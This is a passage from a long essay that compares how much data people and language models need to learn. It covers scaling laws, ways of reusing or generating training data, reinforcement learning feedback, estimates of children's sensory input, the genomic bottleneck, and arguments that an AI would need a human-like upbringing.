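Small networks may hold back self-driving cars, and network size could also help explain why people need less text than language models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the largest language models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If we again treat one synapse as roughly equivalent to one parameter, the brain, with 100 trillion synapses, is about 20 times as large. A short life also limits how much data a brain can get, so evolution may have favored larger networks to compensate.

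A scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, can show how far size alone could go. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who used it to design a DeepMind model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 means that this probability was typically about 5%. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. The three terms have separate meanings:

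- E is the error that would remain even with unlimited size and text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next.
- A/N^a is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra error that comes from the limited amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a as 0.34 and b as 0.28. With that value of b, doubling the text reduces the last term by only 18%.

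Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed amount of computation, a model that is 1% larger must be trained on about 1% less text. This lowers the size term by a% and raises the text term by b%. At the best split, called compute-optimal, the two changes cancel out, so a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. The size term is then b/a, or 0.82, times the text term.

Now let the model grow without limit. Its size term disappears, so the text term can grow to 1 + b/a = 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Since the text term changes so slowly with D, this allows a large cut in the text:

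(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large model would therefore need 8.5 times less text than a compute-optimal one. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants fitted DeepMind's own results poorly and estimated new constants. Qin and colleagues fitted the same formula to different models and text. Both fits give nearly the same ratio as the original.

| Constants | a | b | Most text that size can save |
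|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

With the original constants, a model 20 times as large as a compute-optimal one, like the brain in the comparison above, would need only about 4.5 times less text.

Patel rounds this limit to 10 and uses it to argue against the brain-size explanation. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, and he puts the human advantage at a factor of thousands to millions. Since no increase in size could make up for that, he concludes that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether."

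The limit is higher for a model that is too small for the amount of text it is trained on. The compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers train some small models on 2,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. Under the original constants, an infinitely large model could match one of these models with about 1/140 of the text. Patel's figures for the largest models imply a ratio much closer to 20, so his factor of 10 is about right for them.

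His argument has two weaker points. First, it compares models at equal loss, but the gap between humans and models is only a ratio of amounts of text, and there is no evidence that the two learners end up equally good at anything. Second, the formula describes a single training method that uses each piece of text once. A better method could reduce B or increase b. If b stayed at 0.28, reducing the text needed by a factor of 1,000 would require cutting B to about a seventh of its value, and no formula rules out such a cut.

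### Repeating text without memorising it

The simplest change is to use the text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. With more passes, a model starts to overfit, which means it learns chance details of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. When Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with standard settings, a 300-million-parameter model did best with eight passes. Adding parameters soon stopped helping too, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

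Regularisation discourages a model from fitting such accidents. One common form, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps enlarging it. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay, and that with this setting larger models again performed better than smaller ones.

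They also used ensembling, which means training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 80% in one sentence and 10% in another, and a second model does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.26. Averaging their predictions gives 45% in both sentences and lowers the loss to 0.80, because a confident mistake raises the loss more than a moderate one. Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes. Separately trained models do make different mistakes, perhaps because each learns to rely on only some of the useful clues in the text.

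The table shows how much more text the standard method would need to match each improvement.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | trained |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay | 2.29 times | extrapolated |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models, averaged | 3.75 times | trained |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models, averaged | 5.17 times | extrapolated |

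Averaging the outputs of only three 300-million-parameter models gave better results than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues also trained one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an eight-model ensemble. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and takes less computation to run.

They also repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The loss fell with more text at nearly the same rate for every method, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. The new methods therefore lower B in the scaling law but barely change b. If that holds for larger amounts of text, they will reduce the text needed by about the same factor at any scale. That would be useful to a company, but the factor wouldn't grow to a thousand.

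Repetition may even help less at larger scales. Qin and colleagues fitted a formula for the most new text that unlimited repeats can replace. For a 600-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter, the formula puts this limit at about four times the size of the original dataset. For a 7-billion-parameter model, far larger than any they trained, it puts the limit at about one and a half times.

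That ceiling depends partly on the training settings. Qin and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences, where a batch is the text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that smaller batches make better use of repeated text. With batches of 512, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens reached its best loss, 3.12, after 8 passes. With batches of 64, it kept improving for 20 passes and reached 2.98. Smaller batches make each adjustment noisier, and the noise seems to keep the model from fitting the text too closely. Cutting the documents into different sequences on each pass, along with changing how the model represents tokens, extended the useful passes to 32 and lowered the loss to 2.95.

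Training with small batches is slow because each adjustment has to wait for the one before. Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model to near its best performance on 10 trillion tokens could take over 20 years. Even unlimited processors wouldn't help much with that.

### The Slowrun contest

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a contest to train the best language model on 100 million tokens of web text. That is about 75 million words, which is within the range that a 13-year-old has heard. The model with the lowest loss on other web text wins. Some tracks limit the training time, but one has almost no limit on computation.

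The contest began in February with a loss of 3.402. By 19 March, Q Labs could match an ordinary model trained on 1 billion tokens while using a tenth as much text, by averaging 1.8-billion-parameter models that together had 18 billion parameters. On 23 April the record loss on the unlimited track fell to 3.001, after 68 hours on 32 graphics processors.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, lowered the loss to 2.987 with a method that produces many models using less computation. They save a copy of the same model after every two passes through the text instead of training each model from scratch. They make large adjustments at the start of each two-pass cycle to move the model away from its last solution, then reduce them so that it settles on a new one. Each new copy also learns to match the predictions of the copy before it. They use a small amount of text kept out of training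 to set how much weight each copy gets in the average.

To express a loss as a data saving, they look up how many tokens an ordinary training program called nanochat would need to reach the same loss. Nanochat reaches 3.003 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.967 with 1.4 billion, so a loss of 2.987 corresponds to 1.29 billion, or 12.9 times the contest's limit. The same method gives the other savings in this table. The table counts passes across all the models in an ensemble.

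| Training on 100 million tokens | Passes | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 times |
| One model | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 times |
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | 10 times |
| The new method | 256 | 3.003 | 12 times |
| The new method, larger | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

The first row has a saving of 2.3 before the model has seen anything twice, because the contest's models also have a better design and training method than nanochat. The last two rows show how little further computation adds, since nearly four times as many passes improved the saving by less than a tenth. (On three tests of science and everyday knowledge, the saving was larger, at 16 times on average.)

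Kim and colleagues measured their figure of 5.17 against a stronger baseline, which already repeated its text and used the best model size, so it isn't a worse result than 12.9. The 12.9 already includes most of the possible gain from a larger model, because a contest model has 18 parameters for every token, 360 times the compute-optimal ratio. We therefore can't multiply it by the 8.5 from the scaling law to get a saving of more than 100.

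These results close roughly one order of magnitude of the gap. A model trained on about as much text as a teenager has heard can now predict text as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.3 billion tokens, but the largest models train on tens of trillions. A small community produced much of this improvement in a few months, so it would be rash to treat a 12.9-fold gain as the limit.

### Making more text

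Developers can also create new training text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, did this without help from a stronger language model:

1. They searched the training text for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it.
2. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first.
3. They used that model to write new documents based on the original text, and trained on both.

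Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how the words in one document fit together, but makes little use of the connections between documents. The new documents let the model learn from those connections. Each was often a quite different text about an idea from the original, rather than just a rewording.

In the larger of their two settings, Yang and colleagues had 50 billion tokens of real text and enough computation to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. Their method did better than repeating the real text 20 times, and achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question-answering from having 20 times as much real text. The first extra tokens help more than later ones, so getting 60% of the improvement would take less than 60% of the missing text. Even 50 billion tokens is hundreds of times what a child hears.

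Training can also begin with data that contains no language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts with sequences of patterns on a grid of 12 by 12 cells. Each cell is in one of ten states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A different small random network supplies the rule for each sequence, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues hoped this would teach the model to find hidden rules in what came before, a general skill that also helps with language.

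After training on 164 million tokens of these patterns, models learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster and reached up to 6% lower perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 6% drop means about 0.06 less loss. Training first on the patterns even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, later found that much of this benefit depended on the models' starting values. They reproduced a 5.4% improvement with the original settings. When they gave the numbers that represent each token smaller random starting values, both models improved, but the one that had never seen the patterns improved more and caught up. With total computation fixed, repeating 100 million tokens of real text worked better than every kind of artificial data they tried.

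Adding the patterns to the usual training, rather than replacing part of it, still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the better starting values. The advantage had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. Practice at finding rules may therefore help a learner with a child's amount of language, and children do learn a great deal before they can talk. But even the original saving was 1.6 times, so this can be only a small part of the explanation.

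### Size, computation and the brain

The experiments support Patel's view that size isn't enough. On the same text, even an infinitely large, well-regularised model should do only as well as Kim and colleagues' standard method would with 2.29 times as much text, and a few small models working together do better. However, nobody has trained a network with 100 trillion parameters on 100 million tokens. The largest models in these experiments have a few billion parameters, so any claim about a brain-sized one relies on extrapolating to a model tens of thousands of times larger.

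Adding parameters is also only one way to use more computation. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models on the 10 million and 100 million words that the BabyLM contest allows. At 10 million words, adding parameters to an ordinary model soon made it worse at some tasks. They also built a model that passes each token through the same layers many times, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. With 10 million words and 16 passes, a model of this kind with 28 million parameters averaged 46.2 on three tests, against 45.1 for the best ordinary model. The average dropped slightly with more passes. The models in *q0* do something similar, running ten of their layers five times.

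A brain probably gains from both, since it has a huge number of synapses and signals circulate through it repeatedly. But it also keeps learning throughout life, unlike a language model, and the circuits of the cortex don't closely resemble the layers of a transformer, the kind of network today's language models use. If one of those differences produces a larger exponent b, the saving would grow with the amount of data, which none of the methods above has achieved.

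### Skills added after pretraining

Patel argues that even if pretraining made up for everything a person inherits and learns in childhood, it wouldn't explain why companies still pay hundreds of experts for each new skill a model learns. The experts write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings and prepare market research. A model also makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

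The job adverts show what companies buy, which may be more than a model needs to learn. Companies want a model that handles millions of customers' requests reliably, including unusual ones, and a hundred experts provide more variety than one. Waste also matters less to them, as Patel himself points out, because they train a model once and use it billions of times. Still, it would be strange for them to spend billions of dollars a year on this material if a few examples were enough.

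In reinforcement learning, the model tries the same task many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains why this is slow. If the model learns only whether an attempt succeeded, it gets at most one bit of information per attempt, and it averages a full bit only when it succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because most attempts fail and an expected failure provides little information.

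In pretraining, by contrast, the model predicts each token and then gets the correct one as feedback. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining.

| Training | Tokens processed per result | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, hard maths problems | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, tasks that take people hours | about 1 million | under 0.000001 bits |

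These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord adds that developers can give marks for partial success, which provides more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless comment on a web forum. Ord suspects that the main drawback of reinforcement learning is that it can make a model excellent at the tasks it practises but teaches it much less about everything else.

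Ord's figures measure information per unit of computation, which is different from sample efficiency. The model produces those million tokens itself, so generating them takes computation but no human effort. If it tries one human-written problem 1,000 times, it can get up to 1,000 bits from that problem. That usually counts as one sample and a lot of practice, as with games played inside a world model.

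The comparison with a student is also uneven, because students rarely learn from a pass or fail alone. A student who gets a physics problem wrong can read the worked solution, find the line where they went wrong and ask why that step doesn't work. A page of explanation contains far more information than a mark. Some of the thousandfold difference in attempts may therefore come from the model's poorer feedback rather than from how well it learns.

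The main reply to Patel is that models can learn new things without any of this training. A current model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once, or follow the conventions of a company's code after reading a few files. This in-context learning is closer than training to what the adult does when picking up another programming language, since the model and the adult both start with broad knowledge and a manual. In Han and McClelland's chess experiment, models learning in context needed fewer repetitions than people.

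But those models were worse than people at drawing conclusions from the facts, and a model loses what it learns this way once the text is no longer in its input. A programmer who spends a month on an unfamiliar system knows it better by the end. A model can keep notes, but it has to reread them each time, and notes are a poor substitute for practised skill. Perhaps companies still pay the experts because they want the skill in the model's parameters, and the methods for putting it there need far more examples than the model needs to follow a manual.

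## Counting what the senses and the genome supply

Most comparisons so far count words, hours or moves. But people also take in sights, sounds and touches all day, and they inherit a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If either counts as training data, the gap between people and machines looks very different.

### A four-year-old's eyes

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that a small child has seen more data than the biggest language models have read. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made the argument in 2024, in an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, writes out the sum behind it:

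- A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
- The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about 2 million fibres between them.
- Each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second.

These multiply to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at 2 bytes per token. A person reading 8 hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text. The child has received about 57 times as much data as the model.

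LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know by observing the world and acting in it, and that no system trained only on text will match them. He now has a commercial interest in this view, because he left Meta to found AMI, which builds world models.

He has also lowered the ratio. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he now estimates all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. With the same number of hours and fibres, the visual estimate implies just under 1 byte per second per fibre instead of 10.

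### Redoing the sum

The lower rate is much closer to laboratory measurements. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. They repeated each film 60 to 100 times. The more a cell's activity varies over the course of a film, the more information it can carry. But if its activity at the same moment in the film differs between showings, some of that variation is noise.

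After subtracting the noise, Koch and colleagues found that each cell sends an average of 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on its type. The roughly 100,000 such cells in a guinea pig's eye together send about 875,000 bits per second. A human eye has about ten times as many cells, which Live Science converts to roughly 10 million bits per second.

*Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports rates from about 2 to 21 bits per second in other experiments. LeCun's original figure of 10 bytes (80 bits) per second is close to the most a fibre could carry. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put that maximum at about 100 bits per second, when strong stimuli keep the cell firing fast.

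In an appendix to his essay on sample efficiency, Knoche extends LeCun's calculation to age 12 and corrects it. This table applies his corrections one at a time.

| Change to the sum | Child's visual data divided by the model's text |
|---|---|
| LeCun's numbers, extended to age 12 | 173 |
| 40 trillion tokens of text instead of 10 trillion | 43 |
| 10 bits per second per fibre instead of 80 | 5.4 |
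| Two eyes count as 1.2, because they see much the same things | 3.2 |
| Older children are awake for longer | 3.8 |
| 4 bits of information per token instead of 16 bits of storage | 15 |

The last correction raises the ratio because English is predictable. A reader can often guess the next letter, so a letter carries only about 1 bit of information on average, and a four-letter token carries about 4 bits. Koch and colleagues measured information rather than storage space, so a ratio of 15 is more consistent with their method than a ratio of 4.

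The ratio is probably still too high. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as independent, although neighbouring cells carry some of the same information. The 40 trillion tokens come from a model released in 2025, and if the largest models now train on 100 trillion, the ratio falls to 6. Byrnes adds that many models also train on pictures, which should be counted too.

Even so, a 12-year-old has received more data than a model trained on 40 trillion tokens if vision is counted. In words alone, the model has about 300,000 times as much data as the child. The child's visual data would more than make up for that difference if a bit from the eyes taught as much as a bit of text.

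### How much of it a learner can use

The number of bits in a signal is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. Television static contains a huge number of bits because nobody can predict any of the dots, but a viewer learns nothing from watching it for an hour. Ordinary scenes also contain a lot of unpredictable detail, such as the exact texture of a carpet. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun and Manyika say that a learner should throw away the details it can't predict. By LeCun's own theory, then, much of the child's 10¹⁵ bytes is of no use.

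The rest is highly repetitive. LeCun considers the repetition an advantage, because a learner can only practise prediction on data that is partly predictable. The network that Aw and colleagues trained on children's video learned about motion by practising prediction in this way. But under Chollet's measure of experience, little of the repetitive data would count, because most of it is no longer new to the child.

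The brain also discards most of what reaches the eyes. *The restless brain* estimates that the optic nerve outputs a million bits per second, a tenth of the estimate based on Koch and colleagues, and that only about 10,000 bits per second reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. The table shows how the comparison at age 12 depends on where the bits are counted, again taking the text as 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each.

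| Where one counts | Bits per second | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves, with Knoche's corrections | 12 million | 15 times as much |
| Input to the visual cortex | 10,000 | 1/80 as much |
| Behaviour | 10 | 1/80,000 as much |

The last row comes from Zheng and Meister, who estimated how much information people use to carry out a task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 letters a second, which is 10 bits per second at 1 bit per letter. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so they take in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. For most other tasks that Zheng and Meister examined, the rate was between 5 and 50 bits per second.

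The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't.

Zheng and Meister conclude that a person who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 GB. On this count, the senses hardly narrow the gap. A 12-year-old would have taken in about 2 billion bits, only four times the information in the 100 million words the child may have heard.

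People may also learn from things they never attend to, but Zheng and Meister argue that such learning amounts to very little. They give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to seeing edges in a narrow range of directions. If the range shrinks from 180 degrees to 40, the kittens have learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

Ten bits per second measures how much is learned, not how much data is needed to learn it, which can be much larger. Finding out how often a bent coin lands heads, to within about one percentage point, takes about 2,500 flips, but the answer takes up only about 6 bits, since there are roughly 50 distinguishable possibilities. Likewise, the trillions of tokens in a language model's training text are data, not the knowledge the model retains. Ten bits per second is therefore too low as a count of the child's data, and the optic nerve's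 output is too high. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between them, a range that spans a factor of more than a million.

### Growing up without sight or hearing

Byrnes and *The data black hole at the center of AI* both object to explaining human intelligence by the volume of visual data, on the grounds that blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Brodsky quotes LeCun's answer: "for blind children, it's touch."

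Counting nerve fibres gives a rough test of this answer. Corniani and Saal estimated in 2020 that about 230,000 fibres serve touch across the whole body, and the two ears have about 60,000 between them. If each carried 10 bits per second, like a fibre from the eye, touch and hearing would supply 2.9 million bits per second. A blind child would then receive about a fifth of what a sighted child does, and a deafblind child about 15%. (Byrnes, working from memory, puts vision at more than 99% of the total. These figures give about 80%, but they are generous to touch, because many of its fibres are quiet when nothing moves against the skin.)

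A blind child could still receive more raw data by age 12 than a large text collection contains, as LeCun's answer requires. But if the speed of learning depended on the volume of data, losing four-fifths of the input should slow learning a great deal.

Blindness does delay some motor skills. The psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg followed ten babies who had been blind from birth and described them in *Insights from the Blind* (1977). They began reaching for objects they could hear at around nine months, whereas sighted babies reach for what they see at around five. They walked across a room at about 19 months instead of 12. A blind baby can't see that there is something across the room worth crawling to, so it first has to learn that a sound comes from an object it could hold.

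Blindness impairs language much less. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli, who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When told to look up, she raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds raised their faces. She also distinguished looking at an object from merely touching it. She had evidently worked out from other people's speech and from what her hands could do that "look" meant more than contact.

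Deaf children provide a separate test, because some of them lack language as well as sound. Schick, de Villiers and colleagues (2007) tested whether 176 deaf children understood that other people can hold false beliefs. Those whose deaf parents had signed to them from birth did as well as hearing children, but those with hearing parents, who often have less access to language early on, lagged behind. The lag therefore came from a lack of language rather than from deafness itself. This also weakens a claim in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer words than others, since a child whose family signs all day may see as much language as a hearing child hears.

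Evidence about deafblind people is much weaker than the objection suggests. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after nearly 6,000 waking hours, assuming 10 hours a day. From the age of six she learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand, and she graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Her case shows that a person can be educated through touch alone after early sight and hearing, but not whether touch is enough from birth. People who are deafblind from birth often have conditions that also affect the brain, and many never become fluent in a language. Their difficulties can't be attributed to missing input alone, but their cases don't prove that the input is unnecessary.

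The evidence on blindness rules out LeCun's byte count as the main explanation for how people learn so much. It doesn't show that text would be enough, because blind children handle objects, move about and talk with people who respond to them, and a language model in pretraining does none of this. Children may also learn more per bit from touch than from vision, because they choose what to touch and feel the result at once.

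### Evolution as earlier training

A newborn has seen and touched little, but its ancestors' experience spans hundreds of millions of years. Knoche compares each of their lives to one trial in a very long training run. If all those lives counted as data, people would have used far more than any machine, but almost everything an animal learned died with it. The information a child inherits from evolution comes mainly through the genome, and the genome's size limits how much there can be.

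The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, which takes 2 bits to store, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. (*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 GB, which allows a byte per letter.) Only part of the genome affects the brain. A model with 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 2,500 GB, over 3,000 times as much as the genome could hold. People therefore can't inherit anything like a trained model's list of parameters.

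The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019. Recording which of the brain's 100 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is just over 100 billion. Doing this for all 100 trillion synapses would take 600,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has room for the worm's whole wiring plan. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the plan would fit in about 63,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million bits.

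The human genome has to rely on rules that apply in many places at once. Zheng and Meister describe how this works in the retina, which has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types. Cells connect according to their type, so a single gene can change the wiring at thousands of points across the field of view. A table with one byte for each pair of types would need only 10,000 bytes. Image-recognition networks also apply the same rules at many points across an image.

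Rules like these can preserve much of a network's skill. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues gave each neuron in an artificial network a short label. A much smaller network then calculated the strength of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joined. Although the small network had orders of magnitude fewer parameters, the large networks it produced could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before being trained on any data. The bottleneck thus rules out inheriting an arbitrary set of connections, but animals can still inherit abilities, such as a foal's ability to walk within hours of birth.

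A short code could also specify how to learn. *The data black hole at the center of AI* suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define what counts as an error, while the brain's equivalent of parameters still comes from experience. Inherited drives, such as the wish for approval, would also fit in the genome, as would the useful expectations or fast-learning brain structure that Frank suggests.

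Even a small genome could save the child a lot of data. Someone who inherited the 6-bit answer about the bent coin would be spared 2,500 flips. The built-in assumptions that let Tsividis and colleagues' agent learn new games in minutes would take up very little of the genome's 750 MB. But built-in assumptions help only if they are the right ones, and those that Yang and colleagues gave their networks did little to help them learn the rarer rules of grammar.

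Evolution also can't have prepared anyone for things that didn't exist yet. Genes don't encode the word "spoon", the meaning of a stop sign or the syntax of a programming language. Inheritance can speed up learning about these only through something more general, such as knowledge of objects and other minds or a good way of learning. If people inherit a good way of learning, then evolution and a missing algorithm are compatible explanations, because evolution would have produced the algorithm that engineers would still have to find.

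## Whether a human-like world model would cost as much as raising a child

A person's genome can hold only a tiny part of what an adult knows about the world. The rest has to come from about twenty years of living in it. Some writers have concluded that a machine with an equally rich world model would need an upbringing too. The cost would depend on what an upbringing consists of and which parts a machine could skip.

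### Turing's child machine and Chiang's digients

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He wanted a faster method than writing an adult mind directly. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits, which would take sixty programmers fifty years to write at his own speed of a thousand digits a day. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the child program would be easy to write. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

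*The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010) imagines what that work would be like. In the novella, people raise digital creatures called digients in a virtual world. The company that makes them runs each new digient at high speed for the first few months of its life, so it learns to see, move and handle solid objects in about a week. After that the digients live in real time, because they learn language and social life from people. Years later Ana, a former zookeeper who has raised a digient called Jax, tries to interest another company in the technology. Its researchers want a superhuman intelligence and don't want to pay for the education of a few teenagers. Ana believes there is no shortcut to what they want, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible" and the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce.

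The novella is fiction, so Ana's belief is not evidence. Chiang told Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that philosophical questions prompt most of his stories and that recent research has had no clear effect on them. Researchers have still used Ana's view as an argument. In *Developing AI Like Raising Kids*, an episode of the podcast Human Centered, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls the novella the best example she knows of why genuine artificial intelligence would need caregiving. Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, quotes Ana to support the idea that a machine has to learn about the world through a body, objects and caregivers.

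Ana means that nobody can get the first copy of Jax without going through all the steps, but her phrase doesn't quite express this. A string of digits is incompressible if no program shorter than the string can produce it, yet a computer can still copy a million random digits in an instant, and Ana accepts that a company could copy Jax as often as it liked. Experience isn't incompressible in this sense anyway, since one moment usually looks much like the next. People retain even less information than a compressed record of their experience would hold. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimates that a brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 GB.

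### Three premises

Her argument has three premises:

1. People learn most of their world model instead of inheriting it.
2. Nobody can have this knowledge without the experience it came from.
3. A machine learns no more from an hour of experience than a person does.

If the first claim is true, engineers can't get the model by reading it out of the genome. If the second is also true, they will need to get experience from somewhere. If the third is true as well, a machine will need at least as many hours of experience as a person. Twenty years at 16 waking hours a day is about 117,000 hours, a slight overestimate because young children sleep more.

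To conclude that a human-like world model would cost as much as raising a child, we would also have to show that an hour of experience costs about as much for a machine as for a child.

The first premise is fairly safe because the genome can store so little. But the inherited part might be the hardest to replace. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation all nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. She multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ FLOP per second to get 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 10¹⁷ times her estimate for one human life. If engineers had to repeat all of that, the upbringing would be a tiny fraction of the total computation. Cotra doubts they would need to, because they have better methods than natural selection. Engineers can also build in some useful assumptions by hand, as Tsividis and colleagues did for their game-playing agent.

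The second premise is true only if a learner can use someone else's experience. For example, most people know that Antarctica is cold without having been there, and the Zero-shot World Model learned how cups move by training on recordings of children's lives.

As for the third, machines that start from scratch usually learn much less per hour than people. Cotra converts their training data into human lifetimes of 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2, needed 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II, needed 10,000. (Knoche's more recent calculation for AlphaStar comes to 13,300 years of play, which is only about 420 lifetimes.)

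A machine that already knows a lot can learn from less experience than a person needs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned new games in fewer moves than the typical successful player. So the third premise seems right about the start of an upbringing but may be wrong about the later years. Where machines learn more slowly than people, 117,000 hours is too few.

### Five kinds of cost

"Cost" can mean at least five things here. The table gives rough figures for each, and the rest of this part explains the figures. A "lifetime's computation" means 10²⁴ FLOP.

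| Cost | One person to the age of 20 | A machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of experience | 117,000 | over 1 million hours of video for V-JEPA 2 |
| Calendar time | 20 years | about 2 days for a lifetime's computation |
| Computation | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more in the largest training runs |
| Money | about $325,000 | about $1.7 million for a lifetime's computation |
| Other people's attention | over 100,000 hours | about 17,000 hours for a million judgements, plus billions of hours of writing |

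**Hours of experience.** Developers of large video world models already use more hours than a person lives through.

| Model | Training video | Compared with 117,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1 (Wayve, 2023) | 4,700 hours of driving in London | 0.04 times |
| Genie (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 30,000 hours of platform games | 0.26 times |
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta, 2025) | over 1 million hours, mostly from the internet | 8.6 times |
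| Cosmos (Nvidia, 2025) | 20 million hours before filtering | 171 times |

These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because none of the models understands the world as well as a 20-year-old. An hour of video also differs from an hour of life, because it has no touch or smell and the viewer can't move things in it. But people tend to film and upload the interesting moments, so a million hours of internet video contain far more variety than eight or nine childhoods.

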